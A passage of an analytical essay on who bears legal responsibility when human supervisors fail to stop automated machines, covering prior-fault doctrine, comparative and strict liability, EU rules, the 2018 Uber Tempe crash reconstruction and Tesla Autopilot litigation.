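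In the lower court's opinion in *People v. Decina*, McCurn (1956) reasoned that a driver who was unconscious at the time of the crash could still be guilty if he knew of his condition and could foresee that it would deprive him of control. Decina's conviction was overturned because a doctor had testified about what Decina said as a patient, which both courts considered confidential. The case settled that prior fault can support a conviction, but left Decina's guilt to be decided at a new trial.

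Civil courts also consider prior fault. When a driver falls asleep, the test in the Connecticut Appellate Court's *Smith v. Czescel* (1987) is whether he was negligent in letting it happen. A court can normally infer that negligence from the fact that he fell asleep at the wheel, since people usually feel sleep coming on.

Like Decina, a supervisor who streams a film when she should be watching a machine freely makes a choice that she knows may leave her unable to act. Arizona prosecutors charged Rafaela Vasquez, who supervised an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, on roughly this basis. A supervisor whose attention fades during a long, quiet shift has made no such choice, so it is much harder to find her at fault.

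A distracted supervisor's case also differs from Decina's on causation. If Decina had stayed at home, the children would have lived, so his earlier choice clearly caused their deaths. With the supervisor, somebody still has to prove that she would have stopped the machine in time if she had been paying attention. Her prior fault means she can't use her helplessness when the warning came as a defence, but it doesn't prove that her inattention caused the harm.

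Criminal courts require worse conduct than civil courts do. In New York, a person is criminally negligent if they fail to notice a serious and unjustifiable risk and that failure is a "gross deviation" from reasonable care. In *People v. Faucett*, a 2022 decision reported by the New York Appellate Digest, the court held that a driver's unexplained failure to see another vehicle was not enough. Prosecutors must show that the driver did something blameworthy that added to the risk. Recklessness is more serious because the person knows about the risk and ignores it. An opinion published by the New York Courts cites the case of a man convicted of manslaughter after he skipped his medication, had a seizure while driving a garbage truck and killed two people.

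### Sharing the fault

A supervisor is often the last person who could have stopped the harm, and the law once had a rule that made this decisive. In *Davies v. Mann* (1842), a man tied the front feet of his donkey and left it to graze on a public road. According to Whitney's *Case brief*, a waggon with three horses came down a slope at what a witness called a "smartish pace" and ran over the donkey. At the time, a claimant whose own carelessness had contributed to an accident normally got nothing. The donkey's owner won anyway because, according to Alexi's *Davies v. Mann*, the waggon driver could have avoided the animal by taking reasonable care.

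Lawyers called this the last-clear-chance rule. It was meant to protect careless claimants from a harsh law, so it never directly settled how to divide liability between a supervisor and a manufacturer. But its logic would suit a manufacturer, which could add a cancel key to any dangerous machine and argue that whoever held the key had the last chance to prevent the harm. Even under the old rule, the manufacturer would have had to show that this person had a real chance to prevent it.

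Comparative fault, in which the court assigns each party a percentage of the fault, has largely replaced this approach. If a careless donkey owner were 30 per cent at fault, he would recover 70 per cent of his loss. Courts can divide responsibility among defendants in the same way, as the Florida jury did between a driver and Tesla in the Benavides case. In England, the injured person can often collect the whole sum from any one defendant, and the defendants then settle the shares among themselves.

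In practice the employer usually pays. English law makes an employer liable for an employee's negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. German law, Mayrhofer explains, requires some fault by the employer, such as poor selection or supervision of staff, although the court presumes this fault unless the employer disproves it. French law is stricter on employers. Mayrhofer adds that an employer must also coordinate its people and machines, so it could be at fault for an unworkable arrangement even if every person and machine did their part properly.

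Under English law, an employer is automatically liable only if its employee was negligent. If the supervisor was careful, the injured person has to show that the employer itself was careless.

### Three warnings in a warehouse

In an invented case, a robot carries pallets along an aisle and warns a supervisor at a screen when it predicts a collision. It carries on unless she presses "stop", and takes one second to halt after she does. A visiting lorry driver walks into the aisle and the robot crushes his leg. In the employer's tests, 40 per cent of attentive supervisors pressed "stop" within two seconds of a warning. The table shows the likely result of a claim against the supervisor in England, depending on how early the warning came and whether she was watching the screen or a football match on her phone.

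| Warning | Watching the screen | Watching football |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | Depends on why she did not press | Liable |
| 3 seconds | Not liable | Probably not liable |
| 0.3 seconds | Not liable | Not liable, unless she could have seen the danger earlier |

With thirty seconds' warning, the attentive supervisor has time to look at the picture and think. If she leaves the robot alone because she expects it to steer round the driver, as it has many times before, the Hand formula suggests that she should have pressed the key, since stopping the robot for a minute is a small burden compared with a crushed leg. Her case improves if the employer reprimands people for unnecessary stops, because this adds to her burden and gives the employer a share of the blame. The football fan has no such argument, because she ignored her duty and would almost certainly have prevented the injury by doing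 her job.

The supervisor has three seconds' warning, but the robot takes one second to stop, so she must press within two. If she is paying attention and presses after 2.4 seconds, she is too late but has not been careless. The supervisor who was watching football was careless, but the claim against her fails for lack of causation because, judging by the test results, she would probably have been too late anyway. A French court might still make her pay for the lost 40 per cent chance of stopping the robot in time. But the test results are only evidence of what she herself could have done. If the log shows that she usually responds in 1.5 seconds, the driver's lawyer can use that good record against her, arguing that she would probably have saved him.

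With 0.3 seconds' warning, even an instant response is useless because the robot takes a full second to stop, so the football match seems to make no difference. But suppose a camera on her screen showed the driver climbing over a barrier twenty seconds before the collision. She then had a twenty-second window to cancel and missed almost all of it. Whether she is liable depends on what her job was. If she had to watch the aisle, looking at her phone was a breach that probably caused the driver to lose his leg. If her employer told her to do paperwork until an alarm sounded, it is hard to see why she should have been looking at the camera.

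If the driver had died, prosecutors might have considered charging the supervisor who was watching football and had thirty seconds to cancel. Watching football for half an hour while supervising a machine that can kill people could well be a gross deviation from reasonable care, though glancing at a message probably would not be.

The employer's position is almost the opposite. If the distracted supervisor had thirty seconds, the employer pays because she was negligent. If the warning was shorter, the driver's best claim is that the employer provided a safeguard that most people could not use in three seconds and nobody could use in 0.3. He would still have to prove that a reasonable alternative, such as a barrier or a robot that stops by itself, would have prevented the injury.

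### Who should answer for the harm

On one view, a person who accepts the role of supervisor accepts responsibility for what happens. She knew what the job was and accepted pay for it. Other people relied on her and may have left out other safeguards as a result. This view is close to the legal idea of assuming responsibility, and it explains why she has a duty when a passer-by does not.

But a duty to take care does not make a person liable for every injury. The hospital in *Barnett* had accepted its role and broken its duty, yet it did not have to pay for a death that it could not have prevented. It may also be unclear what the warehouse supervisor accepted. She might have agreed to watch the aisle or only to answer alarms. Botero Arcila (2023), in *AI Liability in Europe*, notes that it is difficult to identify what the person supervising an algorithm should have been responsible for when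 harm occurred.

Htin objects that a regulator who requires someone to do what no human can reliably do is in effect requiring a breach of duty. This goes too far as a description of negligence law, since a person who does everything reasonable has not breached a duty of care. It better describes what may happen in practice, where she may face an investigation, a lawsuit and the loss of her job before a court agrees that she had no chance of doing what was required.

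The opposing view is that nobody should be liable without a real ability to control the outcome. Silva Urdaneta (2026), in *When Humans Retain the Signature but Lose Control*, develops a version of this for decisions made with the help of AI, using the fault-based liability rules of Spain and France. She argues that a person's signature on a decision doesn't prove that the person controlled it. A court should ask whether she had a practical capacity to control the process and whether she used it. Silva Urdaneta proposes four conditions for that capacity:

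- *Access to relevant information.* The warehouse supervisor can see the aisle and the robot's planned path.
- *Functional understanding.* She knows broadly what the robot can detect and when it goes wrong.
- *A real possibility of contradiction.* She can disagree with the robot, and nobody punishes her for stopping it.
- *Effective power to intervene.* Her key stops the robot, presumably in time to matter.

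Silva Urdaneta treats traceability (records of what the system and the person did) as evidence rather than a fifth condition. This makes sense because a supervisor may have full control over a machine that keeps no log, although she would struggle to prove what she did with it. Poor oversight alone does not create liability. Someone must also prove causation, which may include the loss of a chance of a better outcome. If the supervisor lacked control, liability does not automatically pass to the company that used the system or the one that supplied it, because the court must still find out who controlled the relevant conditions.

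The conditions are close to what Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires of high-risk systems. As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises it, people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Silva Urdaneta thinks these requirements could help courts decide how much care to expect, but doesn't think breaching the Act is enough to make someone liable. Kaczmarczyk (2026) finds in *Iluzja kontroli* ("The Illusion of Control") that the Act gives no detailed criteria for when oversight is effective.

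The conditions for being in control are matters of degree. A supervisor might have a blurred camera picture, half a day's training and a manager who frowns at stoppages, and it is unclear how much she can lack before she is no longer in control. It also matters when the court applies the test. A supervisor who has fallen asleep cannot intervene, so the court has to look back to when she was awake and could have asked for relief. Otherwise, *Decina* would have been decided the other way. Someone might even avoid training in order to plead ignorance later, although refusing training could itself count as prior fault.

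The injured person faces the most serious difficulty. If the supervisor had no control, the injured person has to work out whether the employer, the manufacturer or a software supplier set the warning time. These companies hold most of the records, and the injured person may be unable to prove fault against any of them. A rule that is fair to the supervisor can therefore leave the injured person without compensation, which is the main argument for making an organisation pay regardless of fault.

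Some AI scholars support strict liability, which is liability without fault. *Acting with AI* (2026) cites David Vladeck, who argued in 2014 that it may be the only stable way to allocate the costs of advanced AI, and Phillip Morgan, who would focus on defects in the whole system. The organisation can usually afford to pay damages or buy insurance. It also chose the warning time, the staffing and the machine, so it can improve them. Workers' compensation schemes already pay employees injured at work, regardless of who was careless.

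Htin replies that strict liability would burden innovation and could stifle open-source developers, who can't control every use of their software. He also thinks it suits fixed products better than AI systems that change after sale. The objection about developers is reasonable, but it applies less to a warehouse company that chose to run a robot with a 0.3-second warning. *Acting with AI* accepts strict liability where an AI system works like a limited tool, or where nobody can reconstruct how the person and the machine interacted. In other cases, it favors examining the interaction more closely.

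It can also be hard to decide which organisation designed the arrangement. The manufacturer may offer an adjustable warning, a contractor may set it to three seconds, and the warehouse may give the supervisor two other jobs. Under strict liability, the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, but somebody still has to decide who pays him first. Strict liability also doesn't settle whether the supervisor behaved badly. An employer could pay the lorry driver in full and still discipline the inattentive supervisor but not her attentive colleague.

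The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software and AI systems as products. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), it makes a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand liable for injuries even if the company was not at fault, but not for lost money. The injured person must still show that the product was defective, although a court may presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A robot that warns people too late for them to stop it could plausibly be found defective. A warehouse that buys a sound robot but supervises it badly is not selling a product, so claims against it depend on national law.

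The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025 (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026, *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*). Calls for legislation had resumed by October 2026, and Jahangir discussed them with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026).

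## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, where the warning came 0.2 seconds before impact

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test a self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system, and could take over at any moment by braking, steering or pushing down a red knob. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact, less time than the shortest warning in the warehouse example. Arizona prosecuted Vasquez anyway, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment.

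### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The table follows the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, and the times of Vasquez's glances come from its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
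|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object, standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle, standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle, driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle, standing still |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle, riding along the next lane |
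| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; steering round it is no longer possible, and the software suppresses braking |
| About 1 | 43 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | 40 | Suppression ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | Vasquez brakes |

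The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not calculate that she was moving steadily across the road. Instead, it predicted that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Vasquez and other operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people doing so.

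### Why the car did not brake

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or increasing the braking faster than its software allowed. When the software detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the supervisor took over. Uber called this "action suppression" and told the NTSB it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car swerve or brake violently when it didn't need to.

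This was a reasonable worry, because even an accurate detector gives mostly false warnings when real hazards are rare. Sudden braking also endangers the people in the car behind. Other drivers had run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times between September 2016 and March 2018, though the NTSB does not link those crashes to false alarms.

It is harder to see why the car did not alert Vasquez when the one-second delay began. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* states that it did, but the NTSB's reports are clear that the alert came only when the delay ended. Braking for a hazard that isn't there can cause a crash, whereas an unnecessary beep just makes the supervisor glance at the road. Too many beeps would have taught her to ignore them, but that risk doesn't justify omitting them in an emergency; it only justifies limiting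 them.

By the time suppression began, the car could no longer have stopped within Uber's braking limit. At 43 mph it was covering 19.2 metres per second, so

distance left = 19.2 × 1.2 ≈ 23 metres

distance needed to stop = 19.2² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 26 metres

The second figure overstates what the car's brakes could have done, because it is calculated as if full braking started instantly. Uber limited how quickly deceleration could increase to 5 m/s³, so the car would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time left.

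Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at an average of about 9 m/s² on that road, which gives a stopping distance of roughly 20 metres. If the software had braked that hard 1.2 seconds before impact, the car might just have stopped in time, or would have hit Herzberg at a much lower speed, depending on how quickly the brakes took effect.

When the alert sounded a second later, the car was less than four metres from the pedestrian. Even if Vasquez had instantly braked as hard as possible, the car could have slowed by only about 4 mph before impact.

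If a collision was still avoidable after the one-second suppression period, the software could brake up to its limit. If not, it sounded the alert and began to slow the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The NTSB reports no separate reason for this rule, but it fits Uber's general approach of relying on the supervisor in emergencies and minimising violent manoeuvres. As a result, the car braked least when a collision was certain. The NTSB concluded that the rule made testing on public roads more dangerous.

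Volvo had fitted the car with its own collision warning and emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's if both sent them.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its systems switched on, varying how Herzberg walked. Its automatic braking started 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented a collision in 17 of 20 versions, mostly by slowing the car enough for her to get clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in a good result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got similar results with a real car and a moving dummy.

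Volvo's warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. Someone looking down would then have had about 1.4 seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking hard. Many people take longer than that, so the automatic braking would probably have helped more than the warning.

### How much time an attentive supervisor had

Nothing blocked the view of Herzberg from the driver's seat during the last 5.6 seconds before impact. But the car was still coming out of a bend at first, and drivers in a bend don't usually look beyond their own lane. The NTSB therefore also considered the moment 3.9 seconds before impact, when the road straightened and Herzberg was about 74 metres ahead. It concluded that an attentive supervisor would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond.

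A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) and has to stop before it reaches Herzberg. Braking at 7 m/s² takes about 29 metres, which the car would otherwise cover in 1.4 seconds. A supervisor who needs 1.5 seconds to react must notice Herzberg about 2.9 seconds before impact. The table shows how this deadline changes with the supervisor's reaction time and braking.

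| Time to react | Latest moment to notice, braking at 7 m/s² | Latest moment to notice, braking at 9 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.4 seconds before impact | 2.1 seconds before impact |
| 1.5 seconds | 2.9 seconds before impact | 2.6 seconds before impact |
| 2.5 seconds | 3.9 seconds before impact | 3.6 seconds before impact |

The NTSB used a stricter deadline of about two seconds before impact for the supervisor to be braking, because a full stop takes 2.1 seconds. This is cautious, since a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at full speed in the same time.

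Whether a supervisor could have met these deadlines depends mostly on how well she could see in the dark. In the dashcam video, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, which would be too late to meet any deadline in the table. But NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same hour found that people could see considerably further than the video suggests. Police drove the same car towards an officer in dark clothes holding a bicycle, and the driver saw her from 194 metres away. That driver was travelling at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the test is better evidence of what was visible than of what a typical driver would have noticed.

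According to Phoenix New Times' *Self-Driving Uber Crash ‘Avoidable,’ Driver’s Phone Playing Video Before Woman Struck*, the police also made a less favourable estimate, that 85 per cent of motorists could have seen Herzberg from 143 feet (44 metres), about 2.2 seconds away at that speed. They still considered the crash avoidable, because braking would have given her another 0.57 seconds to cross. In that time she would have walked 2.64 feet, about half a foot more than the 2.1 feet she needed to get clear of the car.

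The Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018) reports that police calculated a larger margin, with an attentive driver reacting at 143 feet and stopping 42.6 feet short of Herzberg. The two results must rest on different assumptions. The police result makes sense only if the driver is already braking, or almost braking, at 143 feet.

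Marc Green, a specialist in human error, objects on his website, Visual Expert, that the police ignored how much worse people perform when they supervise a self-driving car than when they drive. This is a fair criticism of the half-foot margin, which a slightly slower reaction would eliminate. Even so, an attentive supervisor would probably have avoided Herzberg or hit her at a much lower speed. A civil claim requires only that this be probable, but a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

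### How the NTSB ranked the causes

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road and the automated system because her phone was distracting her. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

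The agency also listed contributing causes:

- Uber assessed safety risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and did too little about automation complacency.
- Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk, with enough methamphetamine in her blood to impair her judgement.
- Arizona's transport department did not oversee the testing of automated vehicles sufficiently.

Uber had put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to note events on a laptop. In the autumn of 2017 it gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but Uber rarely reviewed the footage. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine of them. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, had never received a reprimand and had won a performance award.

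Green agrees with nearly all of this evidence but thinks the NTSB drew the wrong conclusion from it. He argues in *Death By Uber 4* that the agency described a loss of attention that almost anyone would suffer in Vasquez's position, then named Vasquez as the probable cause. Green would look at who had the most time and knowledge to prevent the crash. Uber had months to design a safer test, and Herzberg could have waited for the car to pass, while Vasquez had a few seconds at most. He suggests that investigators use "probable cause" as a technical term for whatever happened last before an accident. If so, the label works rather like the old last-clear-chance rule.

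The NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil trials for damages. The six recommendations in its final report ask Uber, Arizona, the federal road-safety regulator and an association of state motor-vehicle officials to manage the risks better. None concerns how drivers should behave. In an added statement, Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, accused Uber's managers of complacency too, because they removed the second operator when things were going well.

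Automation complacency may explain why a supervisor's mind wanders, but someone streaming a television show has chosen to pay attention to something else. The NTSB called the 26.5-second glance deliberate. Green answers that people look away because they have learned from experience to expect nothing to happen, and Uber's 18 known offenders suggest that Vasquez's behaviour was not unusual. Because Uber knew about the problem, this strengthens the case against the company more than it excuses Vasquez.

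Green's point about the label is stronger. The public does not read "probable cause" as a technical term, and NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reported that the NTSB had found Vasquez's inattention to be the "main cause". A reader could easily conclude that the NTSB found her more to blame than Uber.

### The prosecution of Vasquez

Prosecutors first considered whether to charge Uber. The crash happened in Maricopa County, whose prosecutors had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest (Jones Day, 2019). On 4 March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. She gave no reasons but, according to Smart Cities Dive, said the video probably misrepresented the crash and recommended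 an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen. The case against Vasquez depended on that question.

The case then went back to Maricopa County, where prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Arizona defines the crime as causing a death through criminal negligence, so prosecutors would have had to prove that her inattention was a gross departure from reasonable care and that it caused Herzberg's death.

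Vasquez's lawyers said she was reading messages in a program for Uber employees on a work phone on her right knee, not watching the television show, which was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat. But she had told the NTSB that the work phone was on the passenger seat, her own phone was in her purse and she was using the car's tablet. The tablet recorded no such use, and according to streaming records, the show played on her account throughout the trip.

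If her lawyers were right, she was less to blame, and Uber perhaps more, because she was trying to do her job. But Uber's rules banned phone use in the car, so she would have needed evidence that the company expected operators to read messages while the car was moving. The defence also did little to rebut the argument about causation, since she looked away from the road for the same five seconds whichever phone she was using.

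Vasquez never stood trial. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Reuters, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, 2023). Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car alone. Riess and Sottile reported for CNN that the offence would become a misdemeanour only if she completed her sentence. Her probation was due to end in July 2026, but news outlets do not seem to have reported whether she completed it or whether the court reclassified the offence.

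Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. It requires a worse state of mind than negligent homicide, but the prosecution doesn't have to prove that the defendant caused a death. The plea therefore avoided the dispute over whether an attentive supervisor would have saved Herzberg.

### Why the late alert did not settle the case

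In the warehouse example, much depended on whether the supervisor had to watch the aisle or only answer alarms. Vasquez had to watch, because Uber's procedures required operators to monitor the road and the system constantly, with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. Operators also had to step in during an emergency whether or not an alarm sounded. Arizona law also requires drivers to take due care to avoid pedestrians and forbids them to watch television while driving. The prosecutor said at the plea hearing that Uber had relied on Vasquez to be the car's "eyes and ears", according to 12News' *Backup driver of self-driving Uber car takes plea deal for fatal crash*.

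Vasquez's cancel window therefore opened when she could first have seen Herzberg, about four seconds before impact or slightly earlier, and closed a little over one second before impact. The alert came after that. Its lateness would have been a strong defence for someone whose only duty was to respond to alerts, but Vasquez's alleged breach was looking away beforehand, which is a form of prior fault.

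Green replies that she could reasonably have expected a timely warning if the car could not cope. Her experience that evening gives this some support, because about 19 minutes before the crash the car had alerted her that its automation was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. An operator who has just had a useful warning may start to expect another. Still, Uber had trained her to watch for jaywalkers, and she knew that the system was experimental. Her expectation makes her lapse easier to understand, but it doesn't change what her job was.

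Vasquez's guilty plea set no precedent for other supervisors, because a judge who accepts a plea agreement does not decide the disputed points of law. Herzberg's family settled with Uber soon after the crash, so no civil court decided how to divide responsibility between the company and its operator. Vasquez was the only person convicted, and her treatment partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, although she was more able to prevent the harm than that term usually implies.

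### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and started again in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. By then it had changed much of the design.

| | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Braking in an emergency | Suppressed for one second | Starts without the delay |
| Braking to soften an impact | No | Yes |
| Limit on how sharply braking builds up | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
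| Earlier positions of a reclassified object | Discarded | Kept |
| People crossing away from a crosswalk | Not expected | Expected |
| Volvo's warning and emergency braking | Off | On |
| Operators in the car | One | Two |
| Checks on attention | Occasional review of video | A chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and a report to her supervisor |
| Top speed in testing | 45 mph | 25 mph |

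Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software and reported that the new version would have identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, at a distance of 88 metres, and started braking with more than four seconds left. Uber was testing its own product against a crash its engineers had studied closely, so this is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar hazard. Uber also told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased since it dropped the suppression. But its cars were now travelling at 25 mph at most, which gives the software more time to check a hazard before it has to brake, so the result may not hold at 45 mph.

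American courts generally don't let a claimant use later changes like these to prove that the old design was negligent, partly because companies might otherwise avoid making them. A claimant could still argue that safer options existed before the crash. Some of Uber's changes, such as moving its radars to another frequency, took months of engineering. But bringing back the second operator required no new technology, since Uber had been putting two people in its cars until about five months before Herzberg died.

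## Tesla's driver assistance in civil and criminal courts

Uber paid and trained Vasquez to supervise an experimental car. People who buy a Tesla take on a similar role, but they are customers who get their instructions from a touchscreen and an owner's manual. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash that one of these drivers failed to prevent. Prosecutors have also charged Tesla drivers with manslaughter, including one who did nothing to stop his car and one who apparently pressed the accelerator to the floor.

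### What the driver has to do

Most of these cases involve Autopilot, which combines traffic-aware cruise control with Autosteer. The cruise control holds a set speed and slows down for the vehicle in front, while Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a later product, can handle much more of a journey. Tesla classes both products as Level 2 on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale, which is separate from the ten-level ladder described earlier. At Level 2, the car helps with steering, accelerating and braking, but the driver must watch the road constantly and remains fully responsible for driving.

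Both products let the driver cancel the car's actions, but they give her no countdown, and she often has to spot the danger without help. Pressing the accelerator overrides only part of Autopilot. The car exceeds its set speed while Autosteer continues to steer, and after six seconds a message on the dashboard warns her that the cruise control will not brake.

In 2019, Tesla's cars checked whether drivers were paying attention by sensing whether they had a hand on the wheel. If drivers ignored the alerts, the car eventually locked them out of Autopilot, which lawyers in the Miami case called a "strikeout". Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, but the company let them switch it on elsewhere. These details come from the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pre-trial ruling in that case by the U.S. District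 Court for the Southern District of Florida.

### What the regulator found

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 because Teslas had repeatedly hit emergency vehicles stopped at the scene of earlier accidents. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) examines 16 crashes into emergency and road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact. Most of the cars gave a collision warning only just before impact, and about half braked automatically.

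NHTSA did not conclude that Autopilot switches itself off so that Tesla can deny it was in use, although the finding could lead people to suspect this. Software that shuts off when it can no longer cope would produce the same pattern. Still, a log showing that Autopilot was off at the moment of impact is almost no evidence of who or what was controlling the car when the crash was still avoidable.

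The drivers had much longer to act than the late handover suggests. Where video was available, NHTSA estimated that they could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds before impact. Detailed data survived from eleven of the crashes, and none of these drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Yet all eleven cars had detected hands on the wheel. Nine gave either no attention alert or none until the final minute before impact, so most of the drivers had passed Tesla's test of attention without reacting to a vehicle parked in front of them.

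NHTSA later reviewed 956 reported crashes from 2018 to August 2023. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) includes 109 frontal crashes for which investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
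| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

At 70 mph, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 70 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.2 seconds without braking. A driver who takes the average 2.7 seconds to respond therefore has to see a stationary obstacle about five seconds before the car would reach it. By that rough test, 54 per cent of the drivers had time to stop. Many of the others could have swerved or at least hit the obstacle more slowly, but it is less certain that they could have avoided it. But of the 135 drivers whose response NHTSA could check, 82 per cent braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

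NHTSA concluded that Tesla was an industry outlier because it combined a "weak driver engagement system" with permissive software. It criticised the name Autopilot for suggesting that the driver is not in control. It also found that Tesla's design discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving, because Autosteer resisted small corrections and then switched off, whereas rival systems paused and resumed. In a further 55 crashes, drivers seemed to have switched off Autosteer by accident while the cruise control kept the car moving, and most of them crashed within five seconds.

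This evidence is more useful for understanding how supervision failed than for estimating how often it failed. It covers only crashes, so it doesn't show how often Tesla drivers noticed a hazard and dealt with it. NHTSA also acknowledged that gaps in Tesla's data left the true crash rate uncertain.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled every model with Autopilot, accepting that the system's controls might in some circumstances not be enough to keep drivers supervising it. Tesla still did not restrict Autopilot to suitable roads. NHTSA opened a second investigation to determine whether the recall had worked, and told Tesla that there had been 20 crashes since the recall.

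### The Key Largo crash

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road near his home in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot had limited the car to 45 mph, but he pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached to the floor for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was severely injured.

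The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and never applied its emergency brakes. About 1.65 seconds before the crash, Autopilot shut down and displayed a visual alert. At 62 mph the car was covering 27.7 metres per second, so

distance left = 27.7 × 1.65 ≈ 46 metres

distance needed to stop = 27.7² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 55 metres

Harder braking, at 9 m/s², would have stopped the car in 43 metres and left McGee about a tenth of a second to react, so the alert came too late for him to avoid the crash. But McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres) away if he had been looking. At his speed, the car would cover that distance in 11 seconds, and he could have spent about nine of them noticing the junction and reacting before he had to brake. Like Vasquez, he let nearly all the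 time he had to intervene pass before the alert appeared.

McGee told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and wasn't looking. He later testified that he knew it was his job to drive safely with Autopilot on and knew the car would not stop for stop signs, but had expected it to stop for a parked car. In the three months he had owned the car, he had received 23 strikeouts. After a strikeout he often pulled over, put the car into Park and back into Drive, and carried on with Autopilot. On the fatal drive he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another.

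### What the plaintiffs said was wrong with the car

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla, and McGee was not a defendant at the trial. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defectively designed and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly about its limits. Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to decide the case in its favour without a trial, but she ruled that a jury should hear the most important claims.

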